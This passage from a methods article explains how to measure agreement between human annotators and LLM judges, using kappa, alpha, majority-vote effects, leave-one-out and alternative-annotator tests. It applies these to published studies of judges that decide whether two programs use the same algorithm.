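| Only A "same" / only B "same" | 15 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
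| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Agreement has gone up, but kappa has fallen by more than half. Each annotator now uses "same" only 7 times, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. Two people who each assigned 7 "same" labels at random would agree on about 87 of the 100 pairs, and the annotators agreed on 90.

The low kappa does reflect a problem that the 90% agreement rate hides. When one annotator answers "same", the other agrees in only 2 of 7 cases, compared with 88 of 93 for "different". This is a concern for anyone who needs reliable "same" labels.

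But the annotators with the low kappa may be just as careful as those in the balanced example. Suppose two annotators each give the right label 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of pairs, whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the pairs are truly "same", but 0.25 if only 5% are. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so kappas from sets with different mixes are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the four counts along with kappa.

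*Idea First, Code Later* contains an extreme case of high agreement with low kappa, in a comparison between the expert and the model judge on 22 editorials. The expert found one editorial that gets a crucial detail of the problem wrong. The published figures imply that the judge missed it and flagged another, so they agreed on 20 of 22 (91%), yet kappa is −0.05. On whether an editorial omits a crucial detail, the expert flagged one and the judge flagged none. Agreement is 95%, but kappa is exactly 0 because a judge that gives the same answer every time agrees with the expert exactly as often as chance predicts.

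Do and colleagues report the same pattern on 200 agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label of three annotators in 98% of runs when judging whether an agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, but kappa was −0.01. They attribute the near-zero values mainly to the rarity of violations. That rarity explains the low kappa values, but it also means that the 98% agreement is almost no evidence that the model can recognise a violation.

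### Three or more annotators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item. For each pair of programs, agreement is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. With three annotators, this is 1 if all agree and 1/3 if one dissents. The observed agreement is the average over all program pairs. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each label was used across all annotators.

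Take ten pairs. Three annotators all answer "same" for five of them and "different" for three. On the other two they split, once 2–1 for "same" and once 2–1 for "different". Observed agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867. There are 18 "same" labels among the 30, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and

κ = (0.867 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.72.

He and colleagues had three people label 600 items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.872. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) instead uses the statistic to measure agreement between repeated runs of language models. A high value there shows that a model gives consistent answers, not that people agree.

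Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), in which the five raters are models, had to leave 645 of 3,133 prompts out of the calculation because at least one rater gave no valid label. Krippendorff's alpha can use every item that has at least two labels. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

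In the ten-pair example, alpha is 0.73, almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Researchers need alpha or a similar measure when some pairs have more labels than others.

Alpha is also useful when the labels have an order. On the four-step scale from "identical" to "very distinct", ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "identical" and "variation" as heavily as one between "identical" and "very distinct". Alpha can weight disagreements by distance. If the steps are numbered 1 to 4 and the weight is the squared difference, the smaller disagreement has a weight of 1 and the larger one a weight of 9. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa do the same for two annotators. Researchers should state the weights they chose, because the choice is a judgement about how much worse one disagreement is than another.

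### What "substantial" means

Many papers describe kappa values in words. The usual scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary, and researchers apply them inconsistently. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reserves "substantial" for values of at least 0.80 and calls anything below 0.40 "poor". *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.40 "moderate".

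Such words can mislead because kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the annotators. The two people who are right 90% of the time have "substantial" agreement on a balanced set and "fair" agreement on an uneven one. Whether agreement is good enough also depends on what the labels are for. The coders in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* have "substantial" agreement on the kind of problem, although they disagree about a third of the papers. That may be good enough to describe a trend but not to decide whether a judge got a particular paper wrong.

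Labels such as "fair" and "substantial" mean even less when the sample is small. A kappa of 0.50 from 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.67, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". If a second expert reversed only the two close decisions on the 15 correct editorials in *Idea First, Code Later*, the two experts would agree on 13, and kappa would be 0.66 instead of 1.

### Why annotators disagree

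A low kappa on a reasonably balanced set can mean that the annotators were careless, that the criterion was unclear, or that the annotators disagreed about how large a difference between two programs must be to count as a different algorithm. These problems need different remedies, and kappa alone is not enough to tell which one is present.

Careless annotators should make mistakes on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Researchers can therefore include a few pairs of programs that differ only in their variable names and see who labels them as different algorithms. They can also show annotators some pairs twice, since a careless annotator will often contradict their earlier label. If one annotator disagrees with all the others, who agree with one another, that annotator's work needs checking.

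When the same people agree well on one question and badly on another, the disagreement is probably not due to general carelessness. The two annotators in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a model's repair contained a certain kind of error, but only 0.49 on errors in its understanding of the bug. In the ethnographic study, two people coding descriptions of rituals reached a kappa of 0.92 for singing in unison and below 0.40 for marching in step. Part of such a gap may come from differences in how often each label occurs, so the label counts matter here too.

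*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another mostly on the texts that human annotators also disagree on. Random human mistakes would not predict where models disagree, so something about those texts must make them hard to label. The paper studies texts rather than programs, but the same check would work for pairs of programs.

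An unclear criterion produces disagreements that cluster around particular cases. In *TerraProbe*, most disagreements were about the boundaries of one category. In *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign*, two doctoral students labelled pairs of code fragments by clone type. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.88 in four sets, but 0.40 in a set of test code, where similar-looking lines can check different components. If the criterion is the problem, annotators who discuss a disputed pair will often find that they read the instructions differently. The researchers can then add a rule and test it on new pairs, because annotators relabelling the old ones may remember what they agreed on.

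Two annotators may still disagree about granularity after such discussions. For example, one may regard breadth-first and depth-first search as the same method in a different order while the other does not, even though each is consistent and understands the other's position. To test for this, researchers can ask the same people to label the pairs twice, once under a coarse written definition and once under a fine one. If they agree under both, they can all read the code, and their original disagreement was about which definition to use. If they still disagree under both, the rules are unclear or the programs are too hard for them.

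The closest human study to this question outside code is by Lee, Kim and colleagues, but these causes cannot be separated using its published result. The study found 80% agreement. Kappa would be 0.60 if both labels were equally common, but −0.11 if the annotators had used one label 90% of the time.

The cause of disagreement also affects how reliable a majority label is. If annotators make independent slips, voting removes most of them. Three people who are each right 90% of the time have a 97% chance of producing the right majority, even on the uneven set where their kappa is only 0.25. Majority labels are less reliable for the rare class. If only 5% of the pairs are truly "same", about a third of the "same" majority labels will be wrong.

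If the criterion is unclear, the majority label reflects the most common reading of the instructions, which may not be the one the researchers intended. Adding annotators makes the label more stable but doesn't correct a misreading.

If people differ about granularity, the majority label records the view of the larger group, but the minority is not mistaken. Suppose 60% of qualified programmers would call a pair "same" and 40% "different". A random panel of three would have a "same" majority 65% of the time and a "different" majority 35% of the time, so the reference label depends on who is on the panel. A judge that consistently applies the minority's definition will then be marked wrong for verdicts that many experts would defend. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for model judges, simulated two such groups. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while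 one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. For researchers who want to represent both views, *AltRA-Test* recommends variants of the test that require the individual labels as well as the majority label.

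## Comparing a judge with the human majority

Once researchers have a majority label for every pair of programs, they can run the judge on the same pairs and count how often it gives that label. If the judge does about as well as the annotators do with one another, the usual conclusion is that it can take over their work. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The majority label is a fit standard for a verdict.
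2. The pairs in the check resemble the pairs that the judge will label later.
3. The judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another.
4. The judge's errors do not favour one of the groups that the researchers want to compare.
5. So the judge may replace the annotators.

### Objections to the premises

The majority label can be wrong. If three annotators each label 80% of pairs correctly and make independent errors, their majority is right on 89.6%, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong on about one pair in ten. More expert annotators make fewer mistakes, but they can still disagree when two answers are defensible. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, specialists with doctorates labelled political texts. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that language models agreed about most, and 60% of the time on the texts that divided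 the models most. Agreement also depends on how the rule is worded. When three people relabelled one set of texts under a more detailed rule, Krippendorff's alpha among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Under the vaguer rule, many of the majority labels could almost as easily have gone the other way, and a judge that chose the other label would have been marked wrong.

A judge that agrees with the human majority on easy pairs of programs may not do so on harder ones. For example, a judge that does well on short Python solutions to introductory problems may do worse on long C++ programs. Dropping the pairs that annotators could not settle causes the same problem, because the remaining pairs tend to be easier. A check also covers only the model and prompt tested, so a new version of the model needs a new check.

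Checking whether the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another takes more than comparing two numbers, because the two numbers often measure different things.

A study that compares two sources, such as human and model-written programs, needs the judge's error rates for each source. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote stories about policy risks with help from an AI system, one on science funding and the other on satellite security. GPT-4.1-mini then read participants' comments and flagged 13.7% in the first experiment and 6.5% in the second as showing an opinion settled before the experiment. The model agreed well with two human raters, but the published agreement figures pool both experiments. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of comments about science funding than about satellites, part of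 the difference would be judge error, and a pooled figure would not reveal it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous, because "replace the annotators" can mean replacing one annotator or the whole panel. In the example with 80% accuracy, a judge as good as one annotator is right on 80% of pairs, but the majority of three is right on almost 90%, so replacing the panel with the judge loses nearly ten points of accuracy. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend limiting claims about replacement to the tasks, criteria and levels of human consensus on which a judge has proved reliable, and leaving disputed items to people.

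### Why agreement with a majority looks better

Suppose three annotators and a judge each label 80% of pairs correctly, their errors are independent, and half of the pairs are truly "same". The judge is exactly as good as each annotator. Two annotators then agree on 68% of pairs, just as two such judges in an ensemble would. With balanced labels, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36. The majority of the three annotators is right on 89.6% of pairs. The judge therefore agrees with the majority on

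0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

of the pairs, and kappa is 0.48. A researcher who sets 0.48 for the judge beside 0.36 for the annotators will think that the judge is better than a person.

Comparing each annotator with the full majority inflates the annotator's agreement score, because the annotator's own vote counts toward that majority. An annotator is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite label, which happens on 16% of program pairs.

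| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator and another | 68% | 0.36 |
| Judge and one annotator | 68% | 0.36 |
| Judge and the majority of three | 74% | 0.48 |
| Annotator and a majority that includes their own vote | 84% | 0.68 |

Only the first two rows measure agreement in the same way, and they show no difference. The judge can seem better or worse than people depending on which of the other rows a researcher picks.

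The effect also appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence*, 13 language models and three people classified texts from 14 political science studies. Alpha between a model and the human majority was on average 0.08 higher than between the model and individual people. The gain comes from voting, whether by people or models, since a majority vote of the models also agreed better with individual people than a single model did, by 0.07.

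He, Shan and colleagues looked for the effect in three software engineering tasks, none of which involves deciding whether programs use the same algorithm. In the first, judges rate summaries of code. In the second, they rate how well commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change) describe what changed and why. In the third, they rate how readable Java code is. For each task, the researchers compared the best judge from an earlier study with the median human rating, which plays the same role as a majority label. They then calculated two human baselines. One is ordinary agreement among annotators. The other compares each annotator with the median of the remaining annotators, which matches the way the judge was scored. All values are Krippendorff's alpha.

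| Task | Annotators per item | Judge and median | Among annotators | Annotator and median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 9 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages, why | 6 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, what | 6 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries, content | 3 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On readability and on the reason for a change, the judge does better than the annotators under the ordinary baseline but worse under the matched one. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also mostly fell short of the matched baseline, and none of them consistently beat the older judges.

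### Disputed items

Researchers sometimes report a judge's results separately for items the annotators agreed on and items they did not. This is useful, but it can also make the judge appear to outperform the annotators when it does not.

In the earlier example, the judge and the three annotators are each right 80% of the time. The annotators are unanimous on 52% of pairs and split two to one on the other 48%. On the split pairs, two annotators picked at random agree a third of the time, because only two of the three gave the same answer, while the judge agrees with the majority 68% of the time. On the unanimous pairs, the annotators always agree with each other, and the judge agrees with them 79% of the time. The judge therefore seems far better than people on the hard, split pairs and clearly worse on the easy, unanimous ones, although it is exactly as accurate as each annotator.

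This happens because the researcher picked the split pairs based on these annotators' disagreements, without considering the judge's answers. A fourth annotator with the same accuracy would get the same flattering result.

He, Shan and colleagues tested this with real annotators. On summaries whose content ratings differed among all three annotators, alpha between GPT-4-turbo and the median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was close to zero. The researchers then used one annotator as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human judge scored above the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, compared with the same two annotators on the same summaries, scored above it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent advantage on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it understands them better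 than people do.

Splitting six annotators into two groups of three also removes the selection effect. One group decides which items are disputed, and the other supplies the ratings for the comparison. GPT-4 had seemed well ahead on disputed explanations of why a change was made, with 0.63 against 0.40 among the annotators. The matched baseline was 0.57, and the lead shrank to 0.03 when separate groups selected and rated the messages.

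Human-Ceiling Agreement, a score that He, Shan and colleagues propose for ranking judges, has the opposite bias. It gives more weight to items on which annotators agree, and it is scaled so that random scoring gets 0 and human agreement gets 1. With three annotators and two equally common labels, split pairs get no weight. The score then counts only unanimous pairs, on which the annotators agree perfectly by definition. The equally good judge in the example would score only 0.58, so with a panel this small, a value below 1 does not show that a judge is worse than a person.

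### Leaving one annotator out

The simplest fair test is to remove one annotator and measure how well that annotator and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and averages the results. No annotator's own vote counts towards their score, and the annotator and the judge are compared with the same votes.

With four annotators, removing one leaves a majority of three. In the running example, the judge and the removed annotator would each agree with that majority on 74% of pairs. With only three annotators, the remaining two will sometimes disagree, leaving no majority. If a coin toss settles those cases, the resulting label is right 80% of the time, no better than one person's, and the judge and the removed annotator each agree with it on 68% of pairs. The comparison is still fair if the researcher uses these two-person labels for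 both. The researcher would repeat the original mistake by comparing the removed annotator's 68% with the judge's 74% agreement with the majority of all three.

*Observational Equivalence* used a version of this test to examine where models differ from people. It removed one of three annotators and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the models matched the removed annotator on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

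### The alternative annotator test

Leaving one annotator out produces two numbers but no rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add such a rule. Their test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of roughly 50 to 100 items. Applied to pairs of programs, it works like this:

1. Remove one annotator.
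2. For each pair, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the removed annotator. The higher count wins, and a tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of pairs on which the judge wins or ties, ρ(judge), and the share on which the annotator wins or ties, ρ(human).
4. Test whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(human) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person.
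5. Repeat for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose annotators A and B and the judge all label a pair of programs "same", and C labels it "different". When C is removed, A and B both agree with the judge rather than C, so the judge beats C. When A is removed, B agrees with both the judge and A, and C agrees with neither, so the judge and A tie.

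The alternative annotator test puts the burden of proof on the judge, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass. In an ordinary significance test, a small sample may fail to show a difference, and a careless reader may take that as proof of equality. For example, the readability judge's shortfall of 0.12 against the matched baseline was not statistically significant, but with only 124 pieces of code, this is weak evidence that the judge is as good as a person.

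Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets of language and image tasks. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones and passed the test on eight datasets. None of the tasks involved judging whether two programs use the same algorithm.

The result depends heavily on the choice of ε. In the running example, ρ(judge) and ρ(human) are both 0.89. With ε = 0, a judge that is only as good as the annotators will rarely pass, because it has no advantage to detect. With ε = 0.1 and 100 pairs, it has about a 70% chance of beating any given annotator, before the correction for several tests. If ε is too large, a poor judge can pass. A judge that tosses a coin wins or ties on 74% of pairs, while the annotator wins or ties on 92%. The difference is 0.18, so with ε = 0.2 and a few thousand pairs, this judge would pass.

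Coin tossing does this well because ties are so common with two labels and three annotators. Ties also inflate the measure that Calderon and colleagues suggest for ranking judges, the average of ρ(judge) over all the annotators. They describe it as the probability that a model is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. A value of 0.74 sounds respectable, so researchers who report this measure should give a coin-tossing judge's score beside it.

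### The z-score in Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask whether one could pick the judge out from a group of human annotators. They tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions, which three people had also graded as right, partly right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. The first step drops every model whose scores have a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score. Correlation is not enough by itself, because a judge that always grades a little too harshly can still have a perfect correlation. The second step compares kappas:

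z = (κ(judge) − μ) / σ.

Here κ(judge) is the average of the judge's kappas with each of the three people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the people themselves. A z-score between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. Han and colleagues call a judge that scores above 1 "super-consistent" and say this could reflect either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

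κ(judge) is calculated against individual annotators, so a majority label does not inflate it. In the running example, the judge's average kappa is 0.36, the same as the annotators', so z is 0. A better judge, right on 95% of pairs, would have a kappa of 0.54 with each annotator.

The weak part of the test is σ, which is calculated from just three kappas, so one erratic annotator can make the test easier to pass. If the kappas are 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, σ is 0.016, and a judge with a kappa of 0.76 fails with a z-score of −1.2. If they are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86, the mean is the same but σ is 0.065, and the same judge passes with a z-score of −0.3.

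The published z-scores also don't fit the stated baseline. Han and colleagues give the average human kappa as 0.801, but they list Llama 3.1 70B, which has a kappa of 0.798, with a z-score of 0.61 instead of a value just below zero. In their results, a z-score of 0 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Recalculating the z-scores from 0.801, with the spread that the listed scores imply, puts all four "super-consistent" models at or below 1, so the kappas are more informative than the categories.

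### Two kinds of error

A single agreement figure doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose annotators label 80 of 100 pairs "same" and 20 "different". One judge misses half of the "different" pairs and makes no other mistakes. A second judge finds all 20 but calls 10 of the "same" pairs "different". Both agree with the annotators on 90 pairs, but the first labels 10 pairs "different" and the second labels 30. Researchers should therefore report the share of the annotators' "different" pairs that the judge gets right and, separately, the share of their "same" pairs.

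*CheckerBench* is a good example of full reporting, though its judge assesses programs that search code for defects. He, Wang and colleagues chose tasks for the human check by programming language, without favouring close calls or particular outcomes, and published the counts behind each agreement figure. These are the counts for whether a program for C or C++ code captures the logic of the defect well enough:

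| | Human majority accepts | Human majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 59 | 7 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 30 |

The judge agreed with the human majority on 89% of the programs. It accepted 94% of those the majority accepted, but also 19% of those the majority rejected.

The human baseline is less satisfactory. Over all 600 decisions, kappa between the judge and the majority is 0.852, and Fleiss' kappa among the three annotators is 0.872. The judge looks almost as good as a person, but the comparison favours it because only the judge is compared with a majority. The published counts allow a rough correction. Two annotators picked at random agree on 93.7% of the decisions. The judge differs from the majority on 44 decisions. Its average agreement with individual annotators is 89.5% if the annotators were unanimous on all 44, and 94.4% if they were split on all 44. The judge matches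 the annotators' 93.7% only if at least 38 of the 44 are among the 57 decisions that split them. That is possible, but a reader who compares only the two kappas would not realise how demanding this condition is.

### Random samples and selected ones

When "different" pairs are rare, a random sample has to be large. With 50 such pairs and an observed success rate of 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 95%. If only 5% of pairs are "different", researchers must label 1,000 random pairs to get those 50. They can instead add pairs that are probably "different", but this changes the agreement figures.

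Ashkinaze and colleagues report two samples of 100 comments each. They drew the first at random. Their model flagged about 10% of comments overall, so they chose the second using labels from a draft prompt, with 55 flagged comments and 45 unflagged.

| Kappa | All 200 comments | 100 random comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A and rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

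On the full sample, the model seems to be as good as a person. On the random comments, it agrees with each rater less well than they agree with each other. Part of the drop comes from how kappa behaves when one label is rare, since raw agreement barely changed, going from 96% to 95% with rater A and from 91.5% to 93% with rater B. Choosing comments by a model's own labels can also inflate agreement with that model. But the random sample contains only about ten flagged comments, so its intervals are very wide (0.39 to 0.93 for the model and rater A) and it cannot show whether the model is worse than a person.

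Rater A also wrote the model's prompt by adapting the written rules, which may explain why the model agrees more with A than with B. Researchers who write the prompt and then label the test pairs themselves may also get higher agreement with the model.

### Uncertainty and prompt tuning

Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, as did He, Shan and colleagues. For 100 labelled pairs, the computer draws 100 pairs at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and calculates kappa for this new sample. Both studies repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare a judge with people, the computer should calculate both agreement figures on each new sample and record the difference, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a cruder test.

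If several pairs come from the same programming problem, the computer should draw whole problems instead of single pairs, or the interval will usually be too narrow. The same caution applies to *CheckerBench*, whose 600 decisions cover only 200 tasks. Drawing new samples of pairs also does not measure whether the judge would repeat its verdicts, so researchers have to run the judge again to check.

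Choosing the prompt that scores best on a set of labelled pairs inflates its measured accuracy. If a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 100 pairs, and the prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best one will score about 87% by chance. Real prompts tend to fail on the same pairs, so the inflation is usually smaller, but not zero. A bootstrap on those 100 pairs would not remove it. The researcher needs a second set of labelled pairs that was not used to choose the prompt, the model or the cut-off between "same" and "different".

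Ashkinaze and colleagues followed this practice. Their two raters refined the written rules over three rounds of 20 comments, then made no further changes to the rules or the prompt. None of those 60 comments appears in the final set of 200. If a researcher changes the prompt after a disappointing result on the final set, that set becomes tuning data, and the next check needs new program pairs.

### Correcting a measured rate

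A judge with known error rates can still give a usable estimate of how many pairs are "different". Let q be the share of pairs that the judge calls "different", s the share of truly "different" pairs that it labels correctly, and t the share of truly "same" pairs that it labels correctly. If p is the true share of "different" pairs, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t).

The first term counts correct "different" verdicts and the second counts false ones. Solving for p gives

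p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose the judge calls 30% of pairs "different", and it labels 85% of the truly "different" pairs and 90% of the truly "same" pairs correctly. Then

p = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 26.7%.

Out of 1,000 pairs, about 267 are truly "different", and the judge labels 227 of them correctly. It also wrongly labels 73 of the 733 "same" pairs as "different", so it labels 300 pairs "different" in total.

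The error rates come from a limited sample, so the corrected figure is also uncertain. If the researchers estimated them from 100 "different" and 100 "same" pairs, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 20% to 33%, even if the original 30% is exact. That interval includes the original figure, so the data do not rule it out.

Applying the same correction to two groups can also hide a real difference or create a false one when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the judge labels 30% of pairs "different" for both human-written and model-written programs, and correctly labels 85% of the truly "different" pairs in each group. If it correctly labels 85% of the "same" pairs for human code and 95% for model code, the corrected shares of "different" pairs are 21% for human code and 31% for model code.

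A more direct method is to have people label some of the pairs from the collection under study. Of the 1,000 pairs, the judge called 300 "different" and 700 "same". Suppose annotators look at 100 pairs from each set, chosen at random, and call 76 of the first and 6 of the second "different". The estimate is

0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 27%,

with an interval of about 23% to 31%. This is narrower than the interval from the formula, for the same 200 human labels, and it does not assume that error rates from an earlier check still hold. The drawback is that every new collection needs new labels.

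Both methods estimate the human reference labels for all the pairs, including any mistakes the annotators make. When annotators consider either answer defensible for some pairs, *Observational Equivalence* suggests reporting a range instead of forcing a label. If 25 of 100 pairs are clearly "different", 65 are clearly "same" and 10 are defensible either way, the share of "different" pairs is between 25% and 35%. Adding annotators would not narrow that range, but defining "same algorithm" more precisely might.

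## What validation studies of algorithm judges have found

Researchers have compared algorithm judges with students' ratings, students' reactions to the judge's own explanations, a second run of the same model, other models, and a rule-based classifier. Three of the resulting figures measure different things. The 0.77 is a correlation, the 0.78 is the share of explanations that students accepted, and the 0.85 is an AUC measured against other models. Only the first two involve people, and neither measures agreement with a blind majority label.

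### Student ratings of similarity

In 2024, Chon and colleagues had 15 graduate students in computer science rate the similarity of 100 pairs of programs. They compared these ratings with GPT-4's scores, which ranged from 1 (entirely different) to 5 (exact copy). GPT-4 was given a written description of each level, while the students rated without guidelines.

GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the students' ratings, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A copied-code detector reached 0.55 and a code embedding 0.52. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.67 to 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.39 to 0.67 for the detector, so GPT-4's lead is probably real. Chon and colleagues write that the embedding has no significant correlation with the human ratings, but its interval, 0.36 to 0.65,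 is well above zero.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about algorithms, because only the step from 1 to 2 on GPT-4's scale separates different algorithms from the same one. Suppose the students rate 20 pairs at each of the scale's five levels, and a judge gives the same ratings except that it swaps the 1s and 2s. The judge is wrong about the algorithm on 40 of the 100 pairs, but its correlation with the students is 0.90, higher than GPT-4's.

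Chon and colleagues also don't report how well the students' ratings agree with each other. Without that baseline, GPT-4's correlation of 0.77 is hard to judge, because it would be poor if two students' ratings typically correlated at 0.9 but good if they correlated at 0.6. They conclude that their detailed instructions work as guidelines for a judge, but they report no test of GPT-4 without them.

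### Students who saw the judge's answer

A year later, Lee and colleagues tested AlgoSim, their yes-or-no judge built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose 60 pairs of programs, 20 that they considered representative from each of three bands of edit distance. Four undergraduates and four graduate students with intermediate programming skills each received an $8 gift card to review the pairs. For each pair, they saw the problem, both programs, and AlgoSim's reasoning and verdict, then wrote "Agree" or "Disagree". The instructions asked for a short reason after "Disagree", which made agreeing quicker.

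Lee and colleagues also asked two language models the same questions. The table gives the share of AlgoSim's outputs that each group accepted, and the kappa among the students.

| Edit distance | Students | Kappa among students | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0.91 | not given | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Over 500 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

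The second column shows how often students accepted the judge's outputs. This may overstate the judge's accuracy, because students who see a judge's explanation may defer to it. If they accepted every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 0.72 would mean that only 60% of the outputs were correct. Lee and colleagues could have estimated this effect by including some deliberately wrong outputs.

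However, the students had to check the reasoning as well as the verdict, so they may have rejected some correct verdicts that came with a faulty explanation. That could also explain why the two models were much stricter than the students on the easiest pairs, where Claude 3.5 accepted 12 of 20 outputs and GPT-4o accepted 13. The students may instead have overlooked real mistakes, and the published figures fit both explanations.

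The kappas need similar care, because they measure how far the students agreed about accepting the output, not about whether the programs use the same algorithm. Suppose two students each accept 72% of the outputs in the hardest band. By chance they would agree on

0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

of them, so a kappa of 0.25 means that they actually agreed on about 70%. If they were reacting only to the verdicts, they also agreed on 70% of the "same" and "different" labels that their answers imply. With both labels equally common, chance agreement on the labels is 50%, and kappa for the labels would be 0.40. In the middle band, the same calculation turns 0.58 into 0.71.

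So the fall in kappa that discouraged Jangra and Muresan from collecting human labels may overstate how much the students disagreed about the programs. Each kappa is also based on only 20 pairs, which means the drop in acceptance from 0.78 to 0.72 amounts to about one pair.

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjective notion of "logic". They say that each student applied a consistent standard but that the standards sometimes differed. If so, the disagreement came from how finely the students compared programs, not from carelessness. They give no figures for the students' consistency.

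Lee and colleagues also do not say how many of the 60 verdicts were "similar" and how many "a novel approach", or how often the students accepted each. The study therefore doesn't estimate the judge's rates of false "same" and false "different" verdicts, which anyone correcting the judge's counts of algorithms would need. These results come from the March 2025 preprint. Lee and colleagues published the paper that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

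The two checks against human annotators concern GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024), which are now far behind the best models. A newer judge could do much better, but these results don't show that it does.

### How well a model repeats its own labels

Spangher and colleagues had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, use their written rules for "same core algorithmic idea" to label thousands of contest programs against official solutions. They do not give the model's version. Their count of the human judgements in their dataset includes none for this task.

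Some of the 2,255 pairs from the contest site Codeforces were labelled twice by accident, and the two runs agreed on 91.8% of the repeated pairs. This measures the labeller's consistency rather than its accuracy, because a labeller that made the same mistakes both times would score 100%.

Even as a measure of consistency, 91.8% is less impressive than it looks, because "different" was rare. Only 294 of the 2,255 pairs, or 13%, had that label. If the pairs that were labelled twice have the same mix, chance agreement is

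0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77,

and kappa is about 0.64. The disagreements also fall heavily on the rare label. The runs disagreed on 8.2% of pairs, so each run would have called about 4.1% "different" that the other called "same". That is nearly a third of the 13% that each run labels "different". Someone who collected the "different" pairs from one run, for example to build a dataset of unusual solutions, would lose almost a third of them by checking against another run.

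Repeat runs give a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. Whenever two runs disagree about a pair, one of them is wrong, so on average at least 4.1% of the labels must be wrong.

Some pairs are almost certain to use the same algorithm because the contest program was taken from an official solution. Spangher and colleagues found 48 such pairs among 449 from the site CodeChef. All 48 were labelled "same", compared with 71% of the other pairs. In another batch, all 872 programs came from official solutions, and 98.5% were labelled "same". Some of the 13 or so exceptions may be correct, because an official editorial can contain more than one method. So the labelling rarely produces a false "different" on near-copies, which is a minimum requirement.

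To find more "different" pairs, Spangher and colleagues added 1,000 Codeforces pairs with very low similarity between their code embeddings. Claude labeled only 328 of them "different", and these verdicts were not checked against blind human labels. Most of the programs may share a core idea with the official solution despite looking nothing like it, or Claude may give many false "same" verdicts on such pairs. A few dozen blind human labels would help show which explanation is right.

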